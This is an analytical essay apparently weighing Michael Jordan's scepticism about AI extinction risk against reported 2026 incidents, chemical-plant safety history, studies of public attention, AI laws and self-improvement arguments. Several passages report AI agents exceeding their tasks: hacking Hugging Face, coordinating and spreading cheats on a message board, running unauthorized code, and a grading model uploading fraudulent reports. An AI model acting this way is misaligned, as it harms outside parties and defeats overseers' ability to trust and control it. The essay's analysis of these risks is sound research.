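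The more serious version of the opposing view doesn't assume that AI is self-aware or malicious. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, wrote that the agents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but carried on, while others refused to take part. If a model will break rules it understands to pass a test, the damage it can do grows with its ability. The economist Joshua Gans used to argue that we should wait for evidence of real harm before restraining AI, but in *It’s worse* (2026) he considers the Hugging Face attack to be that evidence.

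The two readings overlap more than Jordan's tone suggests. Bengio also thinks OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating, which is an engineering fault. He and Jordan disagree about whether better engineering will be enough as models improve. The July attack can't settle this because it involved both a capable model and poor safeguards.

A better test would keep the safeguards fixed and compare increasingly capable models. If good safeguards cut incidents by a factor of 100, but each new generation of models gets past them ten times as often, the benefit will be gone after two generations. If that rate stays flat, Jordan's reading is much more plausible. Researchers would also need to compare equally capable models that differ in whether their training rewarded cheating. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication rose during training, but training both made the model more capable and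 rewarded bad habits.

Other evidence is suggestive. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure internal environment, so OpenAI's carelessness can't be the only cause, although both companies could share a bad practice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded the task and used some deception. It is too early to conclude that such incidents have become rare. Most of the cases OpenAI has disclosed date from May or June, before it tightened its controls, which may favor Jordan, but it found many of them months later. In the most recent case, on October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

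### What chemical engineers learned from disasters

Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, but they do cause explosions on purpose. They ignite a little dust inside a strong steel sphere to find out how violently it burns, and use the result to design safer equipment. OpenAI had a similar reason to test its models' hacking skills, but it made the mistake of using a container that the models could break.

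AI developers could start small when testing agents, as a chemist can start with a few grams. OpenAI had allowed the agents behind the Hugging Face attack an unusually large amount of reasoning. A more cautious test would start with a small reasoning allowance on a machine with no network connection, and staff would increase the allowance only after reading the results.

The profession's record was also poor for a long time. Workers at a chemical plant in Oppau, Germany, used dynamite to loosen caked fertilizer. They had done this about 20,000 times before the pile exploded in 1921 and killed more than 500 people.

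Modern process safety, the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks in chemical plants, owes much to disasters such as the one at Flixborough, England, in 1974. After a reactor cracked, the plant's staff removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which they sketched in chalk on the workshop floor and never properly designed. They restarted the plant without finding out why the reactor had cracked. Two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. Companies now require a formal review before anyone changes a plant. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it resumed testing on July 7, before its security leaders understood what the agents had been doing.

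In 1984, a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant had several safeguards, but managers had switched off the storage tank's refrigeration, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. The company was losing money on the plant and had cut maintenance and staff, which weakened several defenses at once.

Engineers use three main methods to deal with such dangers in advance. One is the hazard study, in which a team goes through the design pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more flow or flow in the wrong direction. A team that did this for OpenAI's test might have asked what an agent would do if its task had no solution, or if it could send messages to other agents.

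Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a chain of failures is. Suppose a reaction starts to overheat once every ten years. The emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the operator misses the alarm one time in 10 and the relief valve sticks one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an explosion happens about once in a million years. But if a power cut disables all three defenses in one overheating out of 1,000, an explosion happens about once in 10,000 years, and most of the danger comes from that shared cause. At OpenAI, one internal service gave the agents both a place to leave messages and a way onto the internet, so in its technical report the company calls for controls that are independent of one another.

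A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes it, and the regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate.

These methods support Jordan's belief that engineering can make dangerous technology much safer. They fit less well with his habit of dismissing the worst scenarios as science fiction. American engineers published a detailed estimate of the risk of reactor meltdowns in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Two months after Jordan dismissed the idea of artificial brains fusing into something more powerful, more than a thousand agents were pooling their work. The agents often got in each other's way and were nothing like a superintelligence, but engineers conducting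 a hazard study are supposed to take such possibilities seriously.

The comparison with chemistry is also imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a gas, can search for weaknesses and tell other agents about them. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of similar valves, but an agent may find a weakness that nobody knew existed, and a stronger agent may find more. Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore much less reliable than one for a chemical plant.

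### Cheating that spreads

Jordan wants engineers to design whole systems rather than perfect a single machine. For safety, this means a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one passes its tests. The Hugging Face attack shows how quickly bad behavior can spread through a group. On July 8, an agent that had found no honest way to solve its task set up the new message board. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and that the agents developed a cheat that worked across the test in under four hours. One of them later found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

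The message board clearly helped the cheating spread. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how many of these agents would have cheated alone.

Tests of single agents can miss this danger. To use made-up numbers, suppose each agent cheats only 1% of the time when working alone. In a group of 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one will cheat, and the others may then copy it. How far the cheating spreads depends partly on how the designer connects the agents. If each honest neighbor of a cheating agent has a 40% chance of copying it, cheating tends to grow when a cheating agent has three honest neighbors, because it produces 1.2 new cheats on average, and tends to die out when it has two, because the average is 0.8. The same models could therefore be fairly safe in one network and unsafe in another, as Jordan's view would predict.

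But fixing the system around the agents may not be enough, because they might carry a bad habit into a new setting. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks agents were using the first message board. After staff cleared that board, agents running on this model found a new way to build one. The developer therefore also has to train models that don't pick up or copy bad behavior, which is the kind of work safety researchers call alignment. Safety also depends on the individual agent. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code but went ahead after another agent told it to, while others read the same message board and declined to join.

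### Where the remedies differ

Both readings lead to stricter limits on testing and stronger containment. OpenAI has adopted much of this. It uses more isolated test computers and wider monitoring, and has a rule that staff should pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

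Jordan's engineers and the safety researchers should also agree on incident reporting. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement to the press that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It published its first six reports under a new framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), but it still decides for itself what to include. The US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress created in 1990, is a stronger model because it can demand documents and testimony after an accident, whereas METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to.

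Liability fits Jordan's interest in incentives, since a company that has to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to contain them. It works best for harms that the company can afford. Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary owned the Bhopal plant, settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people exposed to the gas. If the worst case is much larger than Bhopal, the threat of paying afterward is too weak, and someone has to check the system before it runs.

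The disagreement is sharpest over slowing down. Jordan called the AI companies' appeals for a slowdown "theater", and he may be right about some of their motives. But in August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run of this kind until it had better evidence that its models and safeguards would behave as intended. Flixborough's managers should likewise have kept their plant shut in 1974 until they knew why the reactor had cracked.

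## Extinction warnings, public concern and the law

Jordan objects to extinction warnings whatever the motives behind them. He told Cerf that when superintelligence talk dominates public debate, it harms technological development, young people and the mindset of whole countries. This combines several claims that need different evidence. Warnings might make the public worry less about the harm AI already does, shift lawmakers' attention to speculative dangers, or discourage young engineers from building the systems Jordan wants.

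Jordan complains that people hear about only two futures, superintelligence and extinction. He worries more about relations between labor and capital than about AI deciding to take over. He called the AI companies' appeals for regulation "theater". In his paraphrase, they ask to be saved because they don't know what they are doing, yet they want total control over how governments regulate them. When Schrepel asked him about regulation on November 30, he was still frustrated that the debate was split between people who want to build ever bigger and people who fear the machines will kill us all. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that hearing extinction warnings from the field's leaders is "so demoralizing" for someone aged 20 or 25, and that this probably bothers him most.

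### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The best test of the claim about the public comes from two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025). For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

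Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, participants who read the warnings should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

The warnings made people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the warnings affected ratings of present harms.

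| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, and the other is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. Once they corrected for this, the fall just missed statistical significance, and only the 0.18 increase was clearly significant.

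The fall did not recur in the third study. Its figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in seriousness, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. But a simple average of the two studies still shows a fall of about 0.15 points out of 10, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

People in the third study also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems. This fairly summarizes what the experiments can show.

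These results can't show much about institutions. Participants could give every danger a high score because each had its own scale, but a legislature with time for one bill, or an editor with one front page, has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing a message for years. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the results leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention. The participants also rated familiar harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Jordan's main examples, such as a risk figure from an outdated study, hardly feature in public debate, so there is little public concern about them for extinction headlines to reduce.

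Later research on campaign messages suggests that extinction warnings usually fail to hold people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite years of prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

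Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want stronger regulation and take existential risk seriously, so they probably didn't welcome the result. It is also a problem for Jordan's argument, because warnings that the public ignores can't draw much attention away from other issues. But less than a year after the researchers concluded that extinction messages don't mobilize people, one such message reached an enormous audience.

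### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the distraction claim as it appears in newspapers and blogs and wrote it out formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
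- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians aim their bills at future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the examples, but it doesn't make the objections wrong.

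Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the growing talk of extinction. Executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but so did executives in tobacco and energy, who usually played down the dangers of their products. They find little sign that AI companies steer discussion toward the future. Google, for example, took an image generator offline because of a present problem, its historically inaccurate pictures. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

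Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always a fixed quantity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* likewise argues that someone who becomes worried about one danger from AI tends to take the others more seriously. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data would help with present harms but might do nothing about existential ones.

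The objection about investment is convincing. The one about politicians is less convincing now, since Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks a year after his veto. The reply that attention isn't fixed holds for public worry but not for engineers' working time, because an afternoon spent on containing a superintelligence can't also be spent on hospital records. Jordan's claim is mostly about talent and money, so this reply weakens it less than it weakens the newspaper version.

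### Laws passed and enforced since 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings shift the law toward speculative dangers, the effect should be visible in what governments did next.

The best evidence for the charge comes from Europe. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office can inspect documents, evaluate models, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

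Rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, biometrics, migration and critical infrastructure were supposed to start applying on the same day. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, they will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The delayed rules will require developers to document, among other things, where their training data came from and how accurate their systems are, which is the closest any major law comes to Jordan's demand for provenance.

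But the delay had other causes. The Commission proposed it in a series of packages meant to simplify EU rules for business, in fields including farming and defense. The technical standards companies needed also weren't ready. The original timetable had already put the rules for general-purpose models first.

The package also added protections against present harms, including a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Since August, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. Even the rules for powerful models deal partly with present concerns. They require copyright policies and public summaries of training data, which should interest anyone who wants AI companies to pay writers.

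Slow national governments may be a bigger obstacle than extinction talk. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

Two US states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit such risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below extinction, and the Piper Alpha fire would have met it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It was due to take effect on January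 1, 2027.

These laws could fail to cover what they were meant to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so part of the law may not apply to some very capable models. Its incident-reporting requirement probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal either, because nobody was hurt. Jordan could fairly cite that breach as a real incident that lawmakers left out while writing rules for a hypothetical catastrophe.

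Many more laws address present harms. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Ballotpedia, which tracks American politics, found that 47 states had passed laws on deepfakes by the middle of that year. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. At least five states passed laws on chatbots in 2025. California's law on companion chatbots came two weeks after the state's SB 53.

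Hiring has received less protection. Illinois and New York City have rules on it, and Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it under pressure from business. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding many state AI laws, in which he singled out Colorado's for criticism. He justified the order on grounds of competitiveness, not the risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

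The US government took its strongest action against powerful models in June 2026. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Export controls are a national security tool, so officials may have been more concerned with foreign rivals and attackers than with extinction.

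Britain has so far only proposed an international agreement on AI. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

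| Measure | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Powerful models, copyright | Enforced since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Hiring, education, biometrics and others | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on AI for sexual images without consent | Present harm | In force since December 2 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
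| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Due on January 1, 2027 |
| US federal action of June 2026 | Powerful models | Voluntary framework, plus use of export controls |
| Manchester Compact | Human control | Proposed |
| State laws on deepfakes | Present harm | Passed in 47 states by mid-2025 |

Lawmakers passed many more laws on present dangers than on speculative ones, so the record doesn't support the claim that speculative dangers displaced present ones in legislation. When lawmakers delayed or attacked laws on present dangers, it was usually because of business costs and competition. This evidence is limited, because a count treats a weak law on deepfakes the same as a strong one, and nobody knows what legislatures would have done without the 2023 statement. Britain could become a clearer case of displacement, since Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before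 a dedicated AI bill. If that bill would also have dealt with present harms, those protections will have to wait.

### The Coxon resignation

All the laws in the table predate the largest wave of extinction coverage. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%.

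Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the response to Coxon's post with the response to earlier resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty.

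The argument was old and Coxon was fairly junior, so neither explains the difference. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centers. American opinion turned against them in early 2026, and by September 77% of people in one poll were worried about higher electricity rates. On this account, people already angry about AI's effect on their bills were more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. If that is right, a present harm drew attention to a speculative one, and the anger over data centers did not need to shrink.

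Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Jordan described something similar when he asked how a journalist could avoid writing about Coxon while all the others were. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't tell from the size of the audience whether Coxon was right.

It does make Jordan's worry about attention more plausible than it was in 2024. Researchers could check it by counting news stories about deepfakes, biased hiring software and medical AI in the months before and after September 8. A fall in those stories, compared with the same months of the previous year, would be evidence of distraction in newsrooms, which survey experiments can't measure. Researchers would have to allow for other events, such as the OpenAI agent incidents, that were also taking up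 news coverage.

### Warnings from companies with shares to sell

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting the accusation. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued in October that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story, and that it flatters the people who build the technology. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, had already made the related complaint that technology leaders present themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from their own creations. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put the commercial suspicion most neatly: "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

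Jordan suggested a more specific motive to Cerf. A listed company has to explain its results to shareholders every three months, and if it misses a target, it can say it was busy saving humanity. This is possible, but shareholders would be unlikely to accept the excuse for long, and a company that tells investors its product might kill them gives regulators a reason to restrict it.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence for his charge of theater. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. The next month, TIME reported that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Together, these actions fit Jordan's description of firms that ask for regulation and want to write it themselves, though a company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still resist rules that would cost it money now.

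The motive fits much less well for many of the people who give warnings. Jordan said that young people who resign claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so Jordan's remark is partly true of him, but those shares would probably lose value if governments slowed the industry down, as he wants. Jordan also described many young people at these companies as not really engineers, but Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

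Others have even less to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he told Fortune that criminals misusing AI and AI itself turning bad are very different risks. He warns about both, and criminals are already misusing AI. Bengio, a university professor, was still issuing warnings in November 2026, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Jordan himself exempts Bengio, crediting him with practical work on safety, and accuses Hinton of science fiction rather than greed.

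The fear of intelligent machines predates the AI firms that may have exploited it. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

A warning can be true whatever the motive of the person giving it. Jordan is a scientific adviser to United Masters, but his arguments for paying musicians still deserve a hearing. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a claim on trust, as they do when a company describes the dangers of a model that nobody else can examine. Independent access to the model would address that problem, and both Jordan's engineers and the people he criticizes could support it.

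### Young engineers

Jordan's claim about young people has the least evidence behind it. He offers his own impression, which carries some weight because he is a professor who has spent decades among students. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has a similar impression. In May, Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that LeCun said warnings of mass job losses were making high school students depressed. But students who fear unemployment might be unmoved by talk of extinction.

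Enrollment figures are ambiguous in the same way. In an October 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, 62% of respondents reported that fewer undergraduates had enrolled that fall. Students could have been demoralized, but the job market may also have put them off, since junior programmers were struggling to find work. Some students were moving toward AI, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a new major in AI and decision-making had become the second most popular on campus.

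The pessimism of young mathematicians doesn't settle the matter either, since AI was already doing their kind of work. Jordan conflates two messages when he complains that leaders tell young people either that AI will wipe out humanity or that superintelligence will leave them nothing to do. The second is a forecast about AI's abilities, and many optimistic executives make it without mentioning extinction.

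Extinction warnings may also attract people. Some young researchers choose to work on AI safety because of them, though Jordan might consider that a waste of talent. Coxon is a better example of discouragement, since he said he was leaving the industry altogether. The field lost a trained researcher for nothing if the danger is small, but if it is large, his leaving means one fewer person is speeding up the race he fears.

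To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign engineering students to read about extinction, job losses or the unsolved problems Jordan describes in medicine and transport, or to read nothing. They could then record which courses and internships the students chose over the following year. A single reading might change very little, as with the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study, so it would be better to repeat the material over a whole term.

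## What the argument implies for work on existential risk

Jordan doesn't appear to have given a probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest he came in 2026 was to tell Machine Learning Street Talk that he would hate for robots to take over from us, "and I don't think that's gonna happen." Readers could conclude from his remarks that the risk isn't credible, that it isn't worth thinking about even if it is real, or that ordinary engineering is the best way to reduce it. People who work on the risk are wasting their time if it isn't credible, but they may just need different methods if ordinary engineering is the best way to reduce it.

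### Hinton's argument about copies

*The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton expects AI beings much smarter than us soon. One of his main reasons is that digital minds can share what they learn. A developer can run the same neural network on thousands of machines, let each copy learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy knows what any of them learned. People have to share knowledge by talking, which is very slow.

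A rough calculation shows how slow. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. If a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, a person would have to talk without a break for about 15,000 years to pass on as much, at one sentence every three seconds. (Most of the model's bits wouldn't be new knowledge, so the real gap is smaller.)

Jordan summarized the argument for superintelligence to Cerf as a series of steps: we have worked out how the brain works, we can reproduce it in silicon, we can copy it as often as we like, and combining what the copies learn leads to exponential growth and then superintelligence. He concluded that "none of the steps in this argument is credible."

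Jordan is right that nobody has worked out how the brain works, but Hinton's argument only requires machines that can do what brains do, by whatever method. Since 2023, Hinton has suggested that digital networks may learn by a better method than the brain's.

The evidence on that point is mixed. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that after the Riemann proof, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said superintelligence was arriving. Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Waymo's cars do drive, but they use specialized software, so his objection still applies to general-purpose models. On every task, those models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

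The step about copying is true, since every popular chatbot runs as many copies of one model. Developers also routinely combine what copies learn during training. Thousands of processors run the same model on different data, and the system averages the changes. After release, though, developers usually keep a model's weights fixed, so a copy that learns something in one conversation doesn't pass it on unless the developer later trains on that conversation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their tricks fast enough by writing messages, much as people would.

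Jordan has a good objection to the idea that copies of a model could pool everything they learn. He told Schrepel that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because much of what people know stays local for privacy or competitive reasons. Copies working inside every bank and hospital could learn some of this local knowledge, but their owners would have to agree to share it.

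Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% of the time if they all made the same errors. A crowd of copies is therefore less useful than a crowd of different people, which fits Jordan's view of intelligence as a social product.

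The weakest step is from pooled learning to exponential growth. Twice as many copies can gather at most twice as much experience, and twice the experience usually brings much less than twice the ability. Runaway growth would also require the copies to improve how they learn.

### Is self-improvement a metaphor?

In May 2026, Jordan said that talk of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, feels like a metaphor to him. He said that his field works with recursive algorithms and with algorithms that improve, and that he doesn't see them getting out of control like a virus.

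Six months later, an outside group, METR, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

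So AI is contributing to better AI, and "metaphor" is the wrong word for it. But we can't tell from a doubling alone whether progress will run away, because that also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research.

| How hard each generation is to develop | Months per generation | Result |
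| --- | --- | --- |
| As hard as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on | Runaway within 24 months |
| Twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady progress |
| Three times as hard | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |

A measured speedup of two is consistent with every row, though the pattern in the first row can't continue forever because training runs and chip factories take time. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need to measure the speedup over several generations and estimate how much harder each one was. Outsiders can't do this yet, partly because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

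Rapid self-improvement can also happen without loss of control, since a company could have very fast research and still be able to stop it. The danger is that people can't keep up. If a proper safety test takes three months and a new generation arrives every six weeks, the company will have two newer generations by the time it has tested the first. Jordan doesn't discuss this possibility, although it is the kind of system failure he usually warns about.

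### What METR could say about present risk

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.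 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This supports Jordan's view of the present, since a hostile reviewer would have had every chance to find a serious danger and METR didn't find one. But it is little reassurance about the next few years. If the risk is low because ability is limited, it will rise as ability grows unless the safeguards improve too.

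The review was itself limited, because it was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

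Jordan's complaint about missing error bars applies fully to work on existential risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It also acknowledges that models might be hiding abilities, detect tests more often than expected, or change suddenly as they get larger. Risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could both be called "low", but they would justify very different amounts of work.

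### Ten thousand lives or a smaller risk

Jordan said that the fusing of artificial brains was not even worth thinking about, whether true or not. He came close to saying that the risk doesn't matter even if it is real. He may have meant only that young people have better things to do. Taken literally, though, his claim is true only if the risk is very small or no work can reduce it.

Suppose a funder can choose between two programs that cost the same. The first will certainly save 10,000 lives, perhaps through better hospital data. The second will reduce the risk of human extinction by one part in ten thousand of its size, so a risk of 5% would become 4.9995%. With 8 billion people alive, the second program saves

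8,000,000,000 × *r* × 1/10,000 = 800,000 × *r*

lives on average, where *r* is the risk of extinction. This is more than 10,000 if *r* is above 1.25%. At a risk of 5%, the program saves 40,000 lives on average, and at 0.1% it saves 800.

The result depends at least as much on how far the program cuts the risk.

| Cut, as a share of the risk | Extinction program wins if the risk exceeds | Lives saved on average at a 5% risk |
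| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0125% | 4,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.125% | 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.25% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Never | 400 |

In the last row, the program wouldn't be the better choice even if extinction were certain. Nobody can measure how much the program cuts the risk well enough to tell which row is right, because researchers can't count averted extinctions the way they count patients who survive.

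The program might also raise the risk, because safety research can make a model more useful, which may speed up the race to build the next one. If the program has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one part in ten thousand and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average cut is only one part in 50,000. The risk would then have to exceed 6.25%.

Some people also object to gambling when the alternative is certain. At a risk of 1.25%, the extinction program has only about a 1 in 800,000 chance of saving anyone. But governments routinely accept gambles like this, for example when they pay astronomers to watch for asteroids.

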